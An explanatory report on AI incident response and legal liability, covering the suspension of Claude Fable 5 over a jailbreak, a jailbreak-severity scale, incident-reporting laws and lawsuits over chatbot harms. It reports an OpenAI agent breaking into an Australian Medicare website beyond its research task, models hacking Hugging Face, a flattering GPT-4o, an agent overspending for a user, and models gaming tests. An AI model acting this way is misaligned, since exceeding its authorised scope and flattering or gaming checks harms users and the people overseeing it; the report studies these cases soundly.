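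The clinic can get some of the missing information through its contract with the app builder. It can require the builder to save the model version and the records sent to the model for each answer, to announce changes, and to search past conversations when a doctor reports an injury. When the hospital's letter about the bleeding arrives, the clinic could find out that the app never sent the warfarin prescription to the model, and the builder could look for other patients with the same problem.

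## Responding when an unforeseen harm appears

Once the clinic learns that its app never sent the warfarin prescription to the model, it has to protect the other patients who are using the app that day. First reports of harm are usually incomplete, so the people responding rarely know at first how far the problem extends. They need to work through six steps:

1. Confirm the report. Staff try to reproduce the fault with the same model version, instructions and tools. They save the records before anyone changes the system.
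2. Judge the severity, meaning how bad the harm is, how many people it could reach and whether anyone can undo it.
3. Limit the damage with the quickest measure that works, even a crude one.
4. Tell the people affected, so they can protect themselves, and the authorities.
5. Fix the cause.
6. Restore the service, preferably to a small group first, and check that the fault has gone.

Operators often have to switch off a feature before they have confirmed a report of harm. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a medical app's answers about medicines are injuring five patients a day. If confirming the report takes two days, waiting causes an average of 0.1 × 5 × 2 = 1 injury. Switching off questions about medicines would inconvenience many patients, but they could phone a pharmacist instead. Someone therefore needs the authority to switch off a feature on a weekend without calling a meeting.

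### Between doing nothing and withdrawal

A developer or deployer has several ways to limit damage without taking the whole model offline.

| Measure | When it works | What it costs users |
|---|---|---|
| Close the accounts involved | A few identifiable people cause the harm | Nothing for most people, but a wrongly accused customer loses the service |
| Tighten the classifier | Harmful requests have something recognisable in common | More harmless requests blocked |
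| Lower the usage limits | The harm depends on volume, as with spam | Delays for heavy users |
| Remove a tool, such as web access | The model does harm by acting, not by answering | Products that rely on the tool stop working |
| Return to an earlier model | An update caused the fault | Loss of the update's improvements, and the return of any faults it had fixed |
| Limit the model to vetted users | The ability is dangerous but defenders need it | Everyone else loses the model |
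| Withdraw the model | Nothing narrower works, or nobody yet knows what would | Everyone loses the model |

Suppose a model receives 100 million requests a day, and a tighter classifier stops 99% of a newly discovered kind of misuse but wrongly blocks an extra 0.5% of requests, or 500,000 a day. Withdrawing the model would stop the last 1% of the misuse but block about 200 times as many harmless requests. Withdrawal could be worthwhile if a single successful misuse would be a catastrophe, or for a few days while the developer builds the classifier.

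None of these measures works on weights that people have already downloaded.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. In the month before, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards. Its staff, the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total trying to bypass those safeguards. Amazon researchers still got the model to find software flaws, and the government learned of their report within three days of the release.

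On June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive did not explain the security concern, and officials had described the evidence only verbally.

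The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. None of the narrower measures in the table would have satisfied the order. For example, sending every cybersecurity question to an older model would still have let foreigners use Fable 5 for everything else.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with Amazon and the government and trained a new classifier to block the technique. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, which *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) described as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and on July 1 Fable 5 returned to users worldwide, who had been able to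 use it for three days before losing access for 19.

#### What each side said

Anthropic obeyed the order but called it a misunderstanding. It said the technique was narrow, had led to no known harm and revealed only minor, previously known flaws. It objected to recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding, and argued that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

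The government cited national security, but much less is known about its reasoning. In a June 26 letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the negotiations had brought "significant progress" and that Anthropic had committed to working on standards for security assessments, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, which makes it harder to see why the old ones justified a shutdown.

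Officials had some reason to act quickly. The model was three days old, its twin could attack software better than almost any human expert, and a pause is easier to reverse than a successful attack on a power grid. But the order addressed that danger poorly. It would have let an American criminal keep using the technique while barring a French hospital from using the model at all. It also took Mythos 5 away from defenders, even though they had received it without the cybersecurity classifiers that the technique bypassed.

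*Fable’s Return and Fallout*, which discloses that one of its contributors sits on Amazon's board, describes the order as the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model. It questions whether governments should intervene in releases and argues that any intervention should follow a predictable process. Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they now needed controls based on users' nationality. A developer that could identify its American users on June 12 could have kept serving them.

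When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic planned to let subscribers use only half of their weekly allowance on it until July 7 and to charge extra after that. Some users complained, and Anthropic later extended full access for paying subscribers to July 12.

#### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic's main defence was that the technique gave attackers nothing new, because Anthropic's weaker models could do the same. In the company's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could too. The government has not published any tests that contradict this. Other researchers could check the claim if they had the Amazon report.

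However, these tests covered only what the Amazon researchers had obtained. A technique that gets past a filter on an easy task might also work on a harder one that Fable 5 could do and the weaker models could not. Settling the question would require trying the technique on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its account does not describe such a test. Its claim about the reported flaws is therefore well supported, while its broader claim that the technique posed little danger is plausible but less certain.

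### Grading a jailbreak from 0 to 4

Anthropic and the government had no shared way to rate how serious the Amazon finding was. After the models returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. A reviewer scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Question | Lowest score | Highest score |
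|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Existing tools do as much | It greatly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | On how many tasks or targets does it work? | A single flaw | Many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns it into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
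| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn it? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret | It is already public |

The reviewer adds the four scores and converts the total to a level: 0 (none), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets level 0 whatever its other scores. Otherwise, reviewers can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it, for example, if the jailbreak has revealed a serious, previously unknown flaw in widely used software or if no quick fix exists.

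Adding the scores can produce odd rankings. If every axis runs from 0 to 4, a well-known trick that barely helps attackers might score 1 for capability gain, 3 for breadth and 4 on each of the other two axes, for a total of 12. A secret method that gives expert-level help with one type of attack might score 4 for capability gain, 1 for breadth, and 1 and 0 on the other two, for a total of 6. Reviewers could raise the secret method's level, but they could not lower the level of the trick.

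#### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a common piece of logging software that let attackers take over servers. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find it that month, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would get level 0, even with identical model output, because every security scanner detects the flaw and the capability gain is zero.

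A severity grade can therefore go out of date. A jailbreak that was serious in June may matter less in December because anyone can now download a model comparable to Mythos 5 on some tests. Developers would have to regrade old jailbreaks as other models improve.

The rule about capability gain would also have decided the Fable 5 dispute. A finding gets level 0 if weaker models can do everything the technique makes possible, and Anthropic, which helped write the scale, says they could in this case. The rule is sound, since blocking something attackers can get elsewhere protects nobody. But a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own model's capability gain, and the scores would be more convincing if CAISI or AISI assigned them.

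Anthropic says it will start temporary countermeasures for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms how serious they are. It has opened a reporting scheme for outside researchers and is setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. It has also promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks.

### Returning to an earlier model: GPT-4o

The scale applies only to jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It would not cover the harm from GPT-4o, the over-agreeable model that encouraged some users to stop taking their medication, because nobody had bypassed its safeguards.

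On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made its model too flattering. Two days later it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on April 28 it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI said it had no specific test for flattery before release. Some testers had said the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its other tests and a trial with users looked good.

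OpenAI responded quickly and with little disruption to users because it had kept a working earlier version and knew that the update was to blame. Changing the instructions first was also sensible, since it reduced the problem while the full reversal was under way. But restoring the old model could not help someone who had already stopped taking a medicine. To warn such people, OpenAI would have had to search stored conversations to find them.

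### Eighty-three days to report the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency.

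Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of messages released to parliament. All dates are Australian.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| August 12, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
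| September 11 | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the flaw in the website | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office has been told | 92 |

(Press reports often give 84 days for OpenAI's delay because they count from June 18, the date in the United States.)

OpenAI apparently did not know about its agent's breach of a Medicare portal for the first 54 days. It found the breach while reviewing billions of old training and test runs, which it began doing after its models hacked Hugging Face in July. It then waited at least 29 days before telling Australia. OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account, but now accepts that it should have shared its early findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Its notice was a five-paragraph email to an Australian agency's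 inbox for tips from the public, which the agency checked once a day.

The delay mattered because, from August 12 at the latest, OpenAI knew about the website's security flaw and the site's owner, Services Australia, did not. The agency therefore could not repair the flaw or check whether anyone else had used it. A first notice with the website's name, the date and a phone number would have been enough for the agency to start work.

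Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The direct harm seems to have been small. Albanese said no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*), and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had deleted data or kept its access. But the agent may also have compromised three other government systems (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

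The Australian government was slow too. Its staff took nine days to pass the news from the inbox to the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator. Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for details until September 22, although OpenAI's first email had offered a briefing. Governments could avoid some of this delay by giving developers an emergency contact that is staffed at all hours.

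### What companies must report, and when

As of December 2026, California and the EU have incident-reporting rules in force. New York's take effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has also enacted such rules, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026 | Yes, since January 1, 2026 | No | Yes |
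| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer establishes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | Under the code of practice: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
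| Who receives the usual report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice sets the exact deadlines, which run from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The deadlines bind only companies that have signed the code, including OpenAI.

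In California, fines can reach $1 million per violation, according to CalMatters (2025). New York will fine large developers up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

California and New York require reports only of a "critical safety incident". Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds: death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Both states also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* excludes cases where the developer was running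 a test designed to provoke such deception.

#### Applying the rules to the Medicare breach

If the Medicare breach had counted under each set of rules, and OpenAI had discovered it on August 12, the deadlines would have been:

- August 15 in New York, if its law had been in force
- August 17 in the EU, treating it as a serious cybersecurity breach
- August 27 in California

Even California's deadline would have come two weeks before OpenAI's email. But California's law almost certainly did not cover the breach, because nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and no published evidence suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI. New York's law would not have covered it for the same reasons. The EU's category of cybersecurity breaches fits better, but it is unclear whether the EU's rules cover an agent that a company was using internally and that did its damage in Australia.

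State officials said the Hugging Face hack did not meet California's threshold either, which shows how high that threshold is (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, says the state needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. A lower threshold would bring in more trivial reports, but an AI agent breaking into a government's computers is rare and serious enough to justify a short report even when no one is hurt.

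The deadline's starting point also matters. California's law gives a company 15 days from discovering an incident, although a State Assembly analysis describes the limit as 15 days from the incident itself. Under that description, the deadline for the Medicare breach would have passed in early July, more than five weeks before OpenAI recorded the breach. Counting from discovery is fairer, because a company can't report what it doesn't know, but it also gives a company less reason to search its records. New York partly addresses this problem by counting from when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. That rule would still not have helped during the first 54 days, when OpenAI had not yet looked.

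When a model breaks into a computer, these rules also do not require the developer to tell the computer's owner. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) allows the state office to pass a report to other government bodies but does not require it to. OpenAI could therefore have reported the breach on time in Sacramento, New York and Brussels while Services Australia still did not know about the flaw in its website.

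By January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature its first report on the incidents it has reviewed, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If that report contains few or no incidents after a year in which AI agents repeatedly broke into real systems, lawmakers will have good evidence that the threshold is too high.

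## Proving fault for a harm nobody specifically foresaw

Reporting an incident to a government does not compensate the people injured in it. Suppose the woman who bled after taking ibuprofen with warfarin decides to sue. Nobody at the developer, the app builder or the clinic meant to hurt her, and nobody predicted this particular answer. She could claim negligence, which requires proving that a company was careless, or product liability, which requires proving that a product was defective.

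### The four elements of negligence

In a negligence case she has to prove all four elements.

| Element | What she must prove | Where unpredictability enters |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The company owed her reasonable care | It may say it could not have foreseen any danger to someone like her |
| Breach | It took less care than a reasonable company would have taken | Reasonable care depends on how likely the harm seemed beforehand |
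| Causation | Its carelessness led to her injury, by a route the law counts | The route ran through a model whose answers vary, several companies and her own decision |
| Damage | She suffered a kind of harm that the law compensates | Seldom, since the harm has already happened |

Duty is easy to prove against the app builder, because anyone who offers medical answers to patients can see that a wrong one might injure them. It is harder to prove when a product helps one person hurt another. American law generally does not require a company to protect strangers from someone else's crime, but there are exceptions. Since 1976, for example, California has required therapists to take reasonable steps to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens. It is unsettled whether a chatbot company has a similar duty.

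Claimants must prove damage, which rules out claims over many alarming incidents. For example, OpenAI's agent broke into an Australian Medicare website, but it apparently got no personal information, so few people could prove a loss.

Causation has two parts. The patient must first show that she would probably not have been injured without the carelessness. In the earlier example, 200 people on warfarin got the wrong answer and about 12 went to hospital, two of whom would have gone anyway. For any one of the 12, the chance that the answer caused the admission is about 10 in 12, or 83%. Civil courts usually require more than 50%. If the wrong answer had raised admissions only from two to three, the chance for each patient would be 33%, and all three could lose even though the answer harmed one of them. Courts differ on how far they accept such statistics, so she would also need records of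 what she read and what she took.

She must then show that the injury was not too remote from the carelessness. Lawyers call this proximate cause, and courts often decide it by asking whether the harm was foreseeable.

### A $2 million precaution

American judges sometimes test for breach with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A company is careless if it leaves out a precaution when

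B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and would prevent a $500 million disaster. If the chance of the disaster is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $0.5 million, and the formula does not require the safeguard. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $5 million, and leaving the safeguard out is negligent. The verdict changes at odds of 1 in 250.

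Nobody knows this probability for a new model. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of misuse were usually within a factor of ten of the true risk. If such a forecast gave odds of 1 in 250, the true odds could be anywhere from 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 25, and the expected loss could be from $0.2 million to $20 million. Two honest experts could therefore support opposite verdicts. More testing before release may not resolve the disagreement, because Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at exploiting loopholes in the tests.

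Applying the formula also requires a fair estimate of the safeguard's benefits and burdens. If the safeguard only halves the risk, it reduces the expected loss by $2.5 million at odds of 1 in 100, which barely justifies spending $2 million. If it blocks hundreds of thousands of harmless requests a day, the calculation should also include the burden on those users.

Juries rarely do this arithmetic. They decide what a reasonable company would have done, and may consider industry practice, published standards and the company's own policies. A claimant's best approach is therefore to identify a cheap precaution the company failed to take. The app builder could have sent each patient's list of medicines to the model at very little cost, so even a small chance of serious bleeding would make it careless not to.

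### How specific the foresight has to be

Whether anyone could have foreseen the patient's injury depends on how broadly a court describes it.

| Description of the harm | Was it foreseeable? | Effect of using this description |
|---|---|---|
| The model tells this patient, on this day, that she can take ibuprofen | No | Almost no claim could succeed |
| An app that lacks a patient's list of medicines recommends a drug that is dangerous with one of them | Yes | The court can ask why the app lacked the list |
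| A generative model gives a wrong answer and someone gets hurt | Yes | Almost every injury counts as foreseeable |

Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable and do not require anyone to have foreseen exactly how it would happen. The parties can still disagree about how to define the kind of harm.

Some scholars favour describing the harm broadly, arguing that developers can foresee alignment failures as a class, meaning cases where a model does not behave as its makers intended, even if they cannot foresee a particular one. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, takes this argument seriously but replies that it helps only to show that somebody owed a duty of care, not to divide fault among the people and companies involved. Yao warns that without a way to divide it, either victims get no compensation or developers face liability they cannot predict.

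One of Yao's examples, from a New York Times report, is a man who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. An agent free to negotiate might foreseeably spend too much, but that does not settle how a court should divide the blame between the man, who gave loose instructions, and the company, whose agent could commit him to a large payment without asking him.

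Yao suggests using the interaction log to find where the agent departed from the task the user had authorised. The man had authorised the agent to seek access to the event but not to buy a sponsorship. When someone follows an AI system's advice, as the patient did, Yao would draw on the existing rules for bad professional advice.

This method works only if somebody kept the log. A developer with a zero data retention contract may have nothing to hand over. Warfarin would not appear even in a complete log of the patient's conversation, so a court would also need the clinic's records to see what went wrong.

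The middle description in the table is the most useful for deciding whether a company was careless because it points to something the company could have done differently. "Models make mistakes" is true of every model and doesn't identify any precaution the company could have taken.

#### Blaming the machine

Mukherjee and Chang (2026) warn in *Operational Agency* that an AI system's independence can protect everyone behind it from liability. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The user gave only a general, lawful instruction. The developer can say it supplied a general-purpose tool, and nobody can sue the agents because they are not legal persons.

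Under California's AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability merely by saying that the system acted autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it.

### When a user does harm on purpose

A deliberate crime often breaks the chain of causation between someone's earlier carelessness and the injury, because the law treats the criminal as responsible. The main exception is when the earlier conduct was careless because it risked that kind of crime. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock after several break-ins may be liable when another intruder attacks a tenant.

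The family of a man who died in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University sued OpenAI in federal court on May 10, 2026, claiming that ChatGPT had helped the alleged gunman plan the attack (Brown, 2026, *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*). OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The man's widow has told the court that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

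A warning about a particular user makes it harder for a company to call that user's misuse unforeseeable. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her ex-boyfriend had stalked her with ChatGPT's help. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), filed on her behalf, includes a claim of negligent entrustment, which can also be brought against someone who lends a car to a driver they know is drunk. OpenAI said it first heard of the situation on April 8 and suspended the man's account that day. She sued the next day, and her lawyer said OpenAI had refused to act for months.

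A San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account blocked and to give his chat logs to the plaintiff's lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order protected her while the case continued, but the judge did not find OpenAI liable. The logs could help show what OpenAI could have known, and when.

A single alarm from a safety classifier would be weak evidence about a user, since only one in 527 alarms was real in the earlier example. A victim's letter with a name and screenshots is much stronger evidence. Developers also publish reports on the misuse they detect, so they would find it difficult to call another case of the same kind unforeseeable. The claimant would still have to show that a reasonable company could have stopped it.

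Courts have sometimes treated suicide as an act that breaks the chain of causation. In its written answer in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a case about a 16-year-old's death, OpenAI blamed the harm partly on misuse and unforeseeable use of ChatGPT. Lawyers for other families say the company chose a design that put emotional intimacy ahead of safety. If they can prove that, a vulnerable user's dependence on the chatbot looks much more foreseeable.

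*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence in 2021. He had told a Replika chatbot that he planned to kill the Queen, and it replied with encouragement. A British judge found that this encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. But Chail was the defendant, and the judge did not focus on the liability of Replika's maker.

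### Does testing create evidence against the tester?

A developer that tests for a danger and finds it can no longer say it did not know, so some people worry that companies will avoid testing. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of containing a serious flaw, and the flaw, if left unfixed, has a 10% chance of causing $100 million of harm. A test costs $0.2 million and always finds the flaw, and fixing it costs $5 million. If the harm happens, the chance that a court finds the developer negligent is 30% if the developer never tested and 90% if it found the flaw and ignored it.

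| Choice | Developer's expected cost |
|---|---|
| Do not test | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 × $100 million = $0.6 million |
| Test, and fix any flaw | $0.2 million + 0.2 × $5 million = $1.2 million |
| Test, and ignore any flaw | $0.2 million + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × $100 million = $2 million |

The developer saves money by not testing, even though an untested model causes $2 million of harm on average and preventing that harm would cost only $1.2 million. The worry is therefore justified if courts are lenient towards companies that don't test.

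The usual reply is that negligence also covers what a company should have known. If a reasonable developer would have run the test, skipping it is careless. In the example, if courts find developers who skip the test negligent 90% of the time, skipping it costs an average of $1.8 million, and testing and fixing becomes the cheapest choice.

Evidence of safety work can also help a developer defend itself. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case over false statements by ChatGPT. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court treated OpenAI's extensive efforts to reduce such errors as evidence that it had not been negligent. The court also relied on OpenAI's warnings to users that ChatGPT could be wrong. The ruling is limited support for a company facing a claim over a death, because it is one trial court's decision about defamation.

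Internal warnings can count against a company that ignored them. State lawsuits against OpenAI cite whistleblowers and internal critics to argue that the company should have known its products were dangerous. A developer can protect itself better by recording how it responded to each finding than by having fewer findings.

A chatbot's statements about itself may become part of a case. Robby Starbuck, an American activist, is suing Google and alleges that it deliberately built bias against him into its AI model. He says he learned this from the chatbot. In July, the judge thought it too early to reject that possibility and left the new legal questions for later (Claims Journal, 2026). Since models often make false statements about themselves, a court should want much better evidence before finding that Google deliberately built in the bias.

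### How product liability differs

Under strict product liability, a claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that the company was careless. American law recognises three main kinds of defect: manufacturing defects, design defects and missing warnings. A manufacturing defect makes one item differ from its intended design, like a bottle with a crack. Copies of software are normally identical, so they seldom have manufacturing defects, and most claims against AI companies concern the other two kinds.

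Courts have two common tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Raine family argues that ChatGPT fails this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a post on a University of Minnesota law journal's site. Under the second, courts weigh the product's risks against its benefits and usually consider whether a safer design was practical. The patient could propose, as a safer design, an app that refuses to answer questions about medicines until it has the user's prescriptions.

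A product can also be defective because the seller failed to warn of a danger. In November 2026, a North Carolina couple took Google to court because their daughter, aged 13, had for months used its AI tools on a school laptop to talk about suicidal thoughts. *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (Love, 2026) reports their allegation that Google added AI to its school products without giving parents and administrators fair warning. A warning shown only to the girl would not have reached the adults who could protect her.

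| Claim | What the claimant must prove about the company or product | How much foresight matters |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company was careless | A great deal, for duty, breach and causation |
| Design defect, by consumer expectations | The product was less safe than ordinary users expect | Less, though the use must usually be foreseeable |
| Design defect, by risks and benefits | The design's risks outweighed its benefits | Often a good deal, since many states count only foreseeable risks |
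| Failure to warn | The seller gave no adequate warning | Usually the danger must have been known or knowable |

Strict liability makes it easier to sue over an unpredictable model, but the parties can still argue about what the developer could have known.

It also applies only to products, and courts have traditionally regarded software as a service. Negligence covers both. In California's social media litigation, a judge held that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims continue. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The Platform Is the Product*. An AI company can therefore still lose at trial even if a court decides that its model is not a product.

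### The EU's new rules from December 9, 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive settles part of this dispute by listing software as a product. It covers AI systems whether they run on a customer's device or on a provider's computers. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after that date, and the 1985 rules still cover earlier products.

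A person can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. A company cannot claim for its own losses. The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to prove fault.

The directive helps with the first and third of these. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, while protecting trade secrets. The court then has to presume that the product was defective if:

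- the company does not disclose the evidence;
- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
- an obvious malfunction during normal or foreseeable use caused the damage.

If a claimant has shown a defect and her injury is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the injury. In a technically complex case, if proving the defect or its effect would be excessively difficult, she only has to show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely. The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

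These rules would greatly help the patient in Europe. She could get the app builder's records of what it sent to the model, and she would not need to explain how billions of weights produced the answer.

The app builder might still argue that the app's answer was only information. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its column wrongly told readers to leave a horseradish poultice on for hours instead of minutes. The patient could argue that her case is different because the software failed to use her prescriptions, but no court has yet applied the revised directive to a chatbot's advice.

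#### Defects that nobody could discover

A company can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is objective, so a developer gains nothing by failing to run a test that other experts knew how to run. Member states have some freedom to restrict or remove this defence.

Under the directive, the defence also fails if the fault became discoverable after release, while the manufacturer still controlled the product through updates. Suppose a company launches an app in January 2027, researchers publish a way to detect its fault in March, and the fault injures someone in June. If the company could still update the app in March, it cannot rely on what people knew in January.

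Normally, a manufacturer can also defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It loses this defence if the defect came from an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 is the kind of update that could lose a manufacturer this defence.

A developer that runs its model on its own service keeps control of it for as long as the service runs. It is less clear whether open-weight developers keep control, because the directive counts the ability to supply updates as control, and these developers can publish new versions but cannot make anyone install them. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which would protect a hobbyist more than a large company.

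### The American lawsuits in December 2026

American courts have decided little about chatbots relative to the number of lawsuits. Most rulings so far concern whether a case may continue, not whether the allegations are true. Settlements end cases without deciding who was right.

| Case | What the plaintiffs allege | What a court has decided | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | A chatbot app's design contributed to a 14-year-old's suicide | Most claims could continue (May 2025) | Settled before trial |
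| *Raine v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT encouraged a 16-year-old's suicide | No reported ruling on liability | Pending |
| Coordinated ChatGPT cases | ChatGPT contributed to suicides, delusions and other psychological harm | One judge will manage them together | 33 cases pending |
| Florida's suit | ChatGPT is a dangerous product that contributed to shootings and suicides | No reported ruling on liability | Pending |
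| Eight other states' suits | OpenAI made false safety claims and misused children's data | No reported ruling on liability | Pending in eight state courts |
| Texas's suit | OpenAI deceived and harmed Texans | No reported ruling on liability | Pending |

#### The families' cases

After her son died in 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot app Character.AI, along with Google and the app's founders. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let several claims go forward, including wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, but dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) called the ruling the first of its kind. The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the boy's death.

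Adam Raine started using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and died in April 2025. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, his parents' complaint alleges that the chatbot encouraged and instructed him in self-harm. Their case is in San Francisco's state court, which is also handling the coordinated lawsuits.

Those lawsuits began as separate complaints around California. In February 2026 the San Francisco court agreed to coordinate 12 of them, according to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes one of them, in which the family of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin blames an upgrade to the GPT-4o model for his mental illness and suicide. By December 1 there were 33 cases before Judge Ethan Schulman. The newest plaintiffs include the father of a 15-year-old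 from Lebanon, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

Coordination saves the court from deciding the same questions 33 times, but each family still has to prove its own case. The Lebanese boy's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that he had no history of mental health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause for his death. If they can prove that, it will help them show causation. A family whose child already had mental health problems would need other evidence that the harm would not have happened without ChatGPT.

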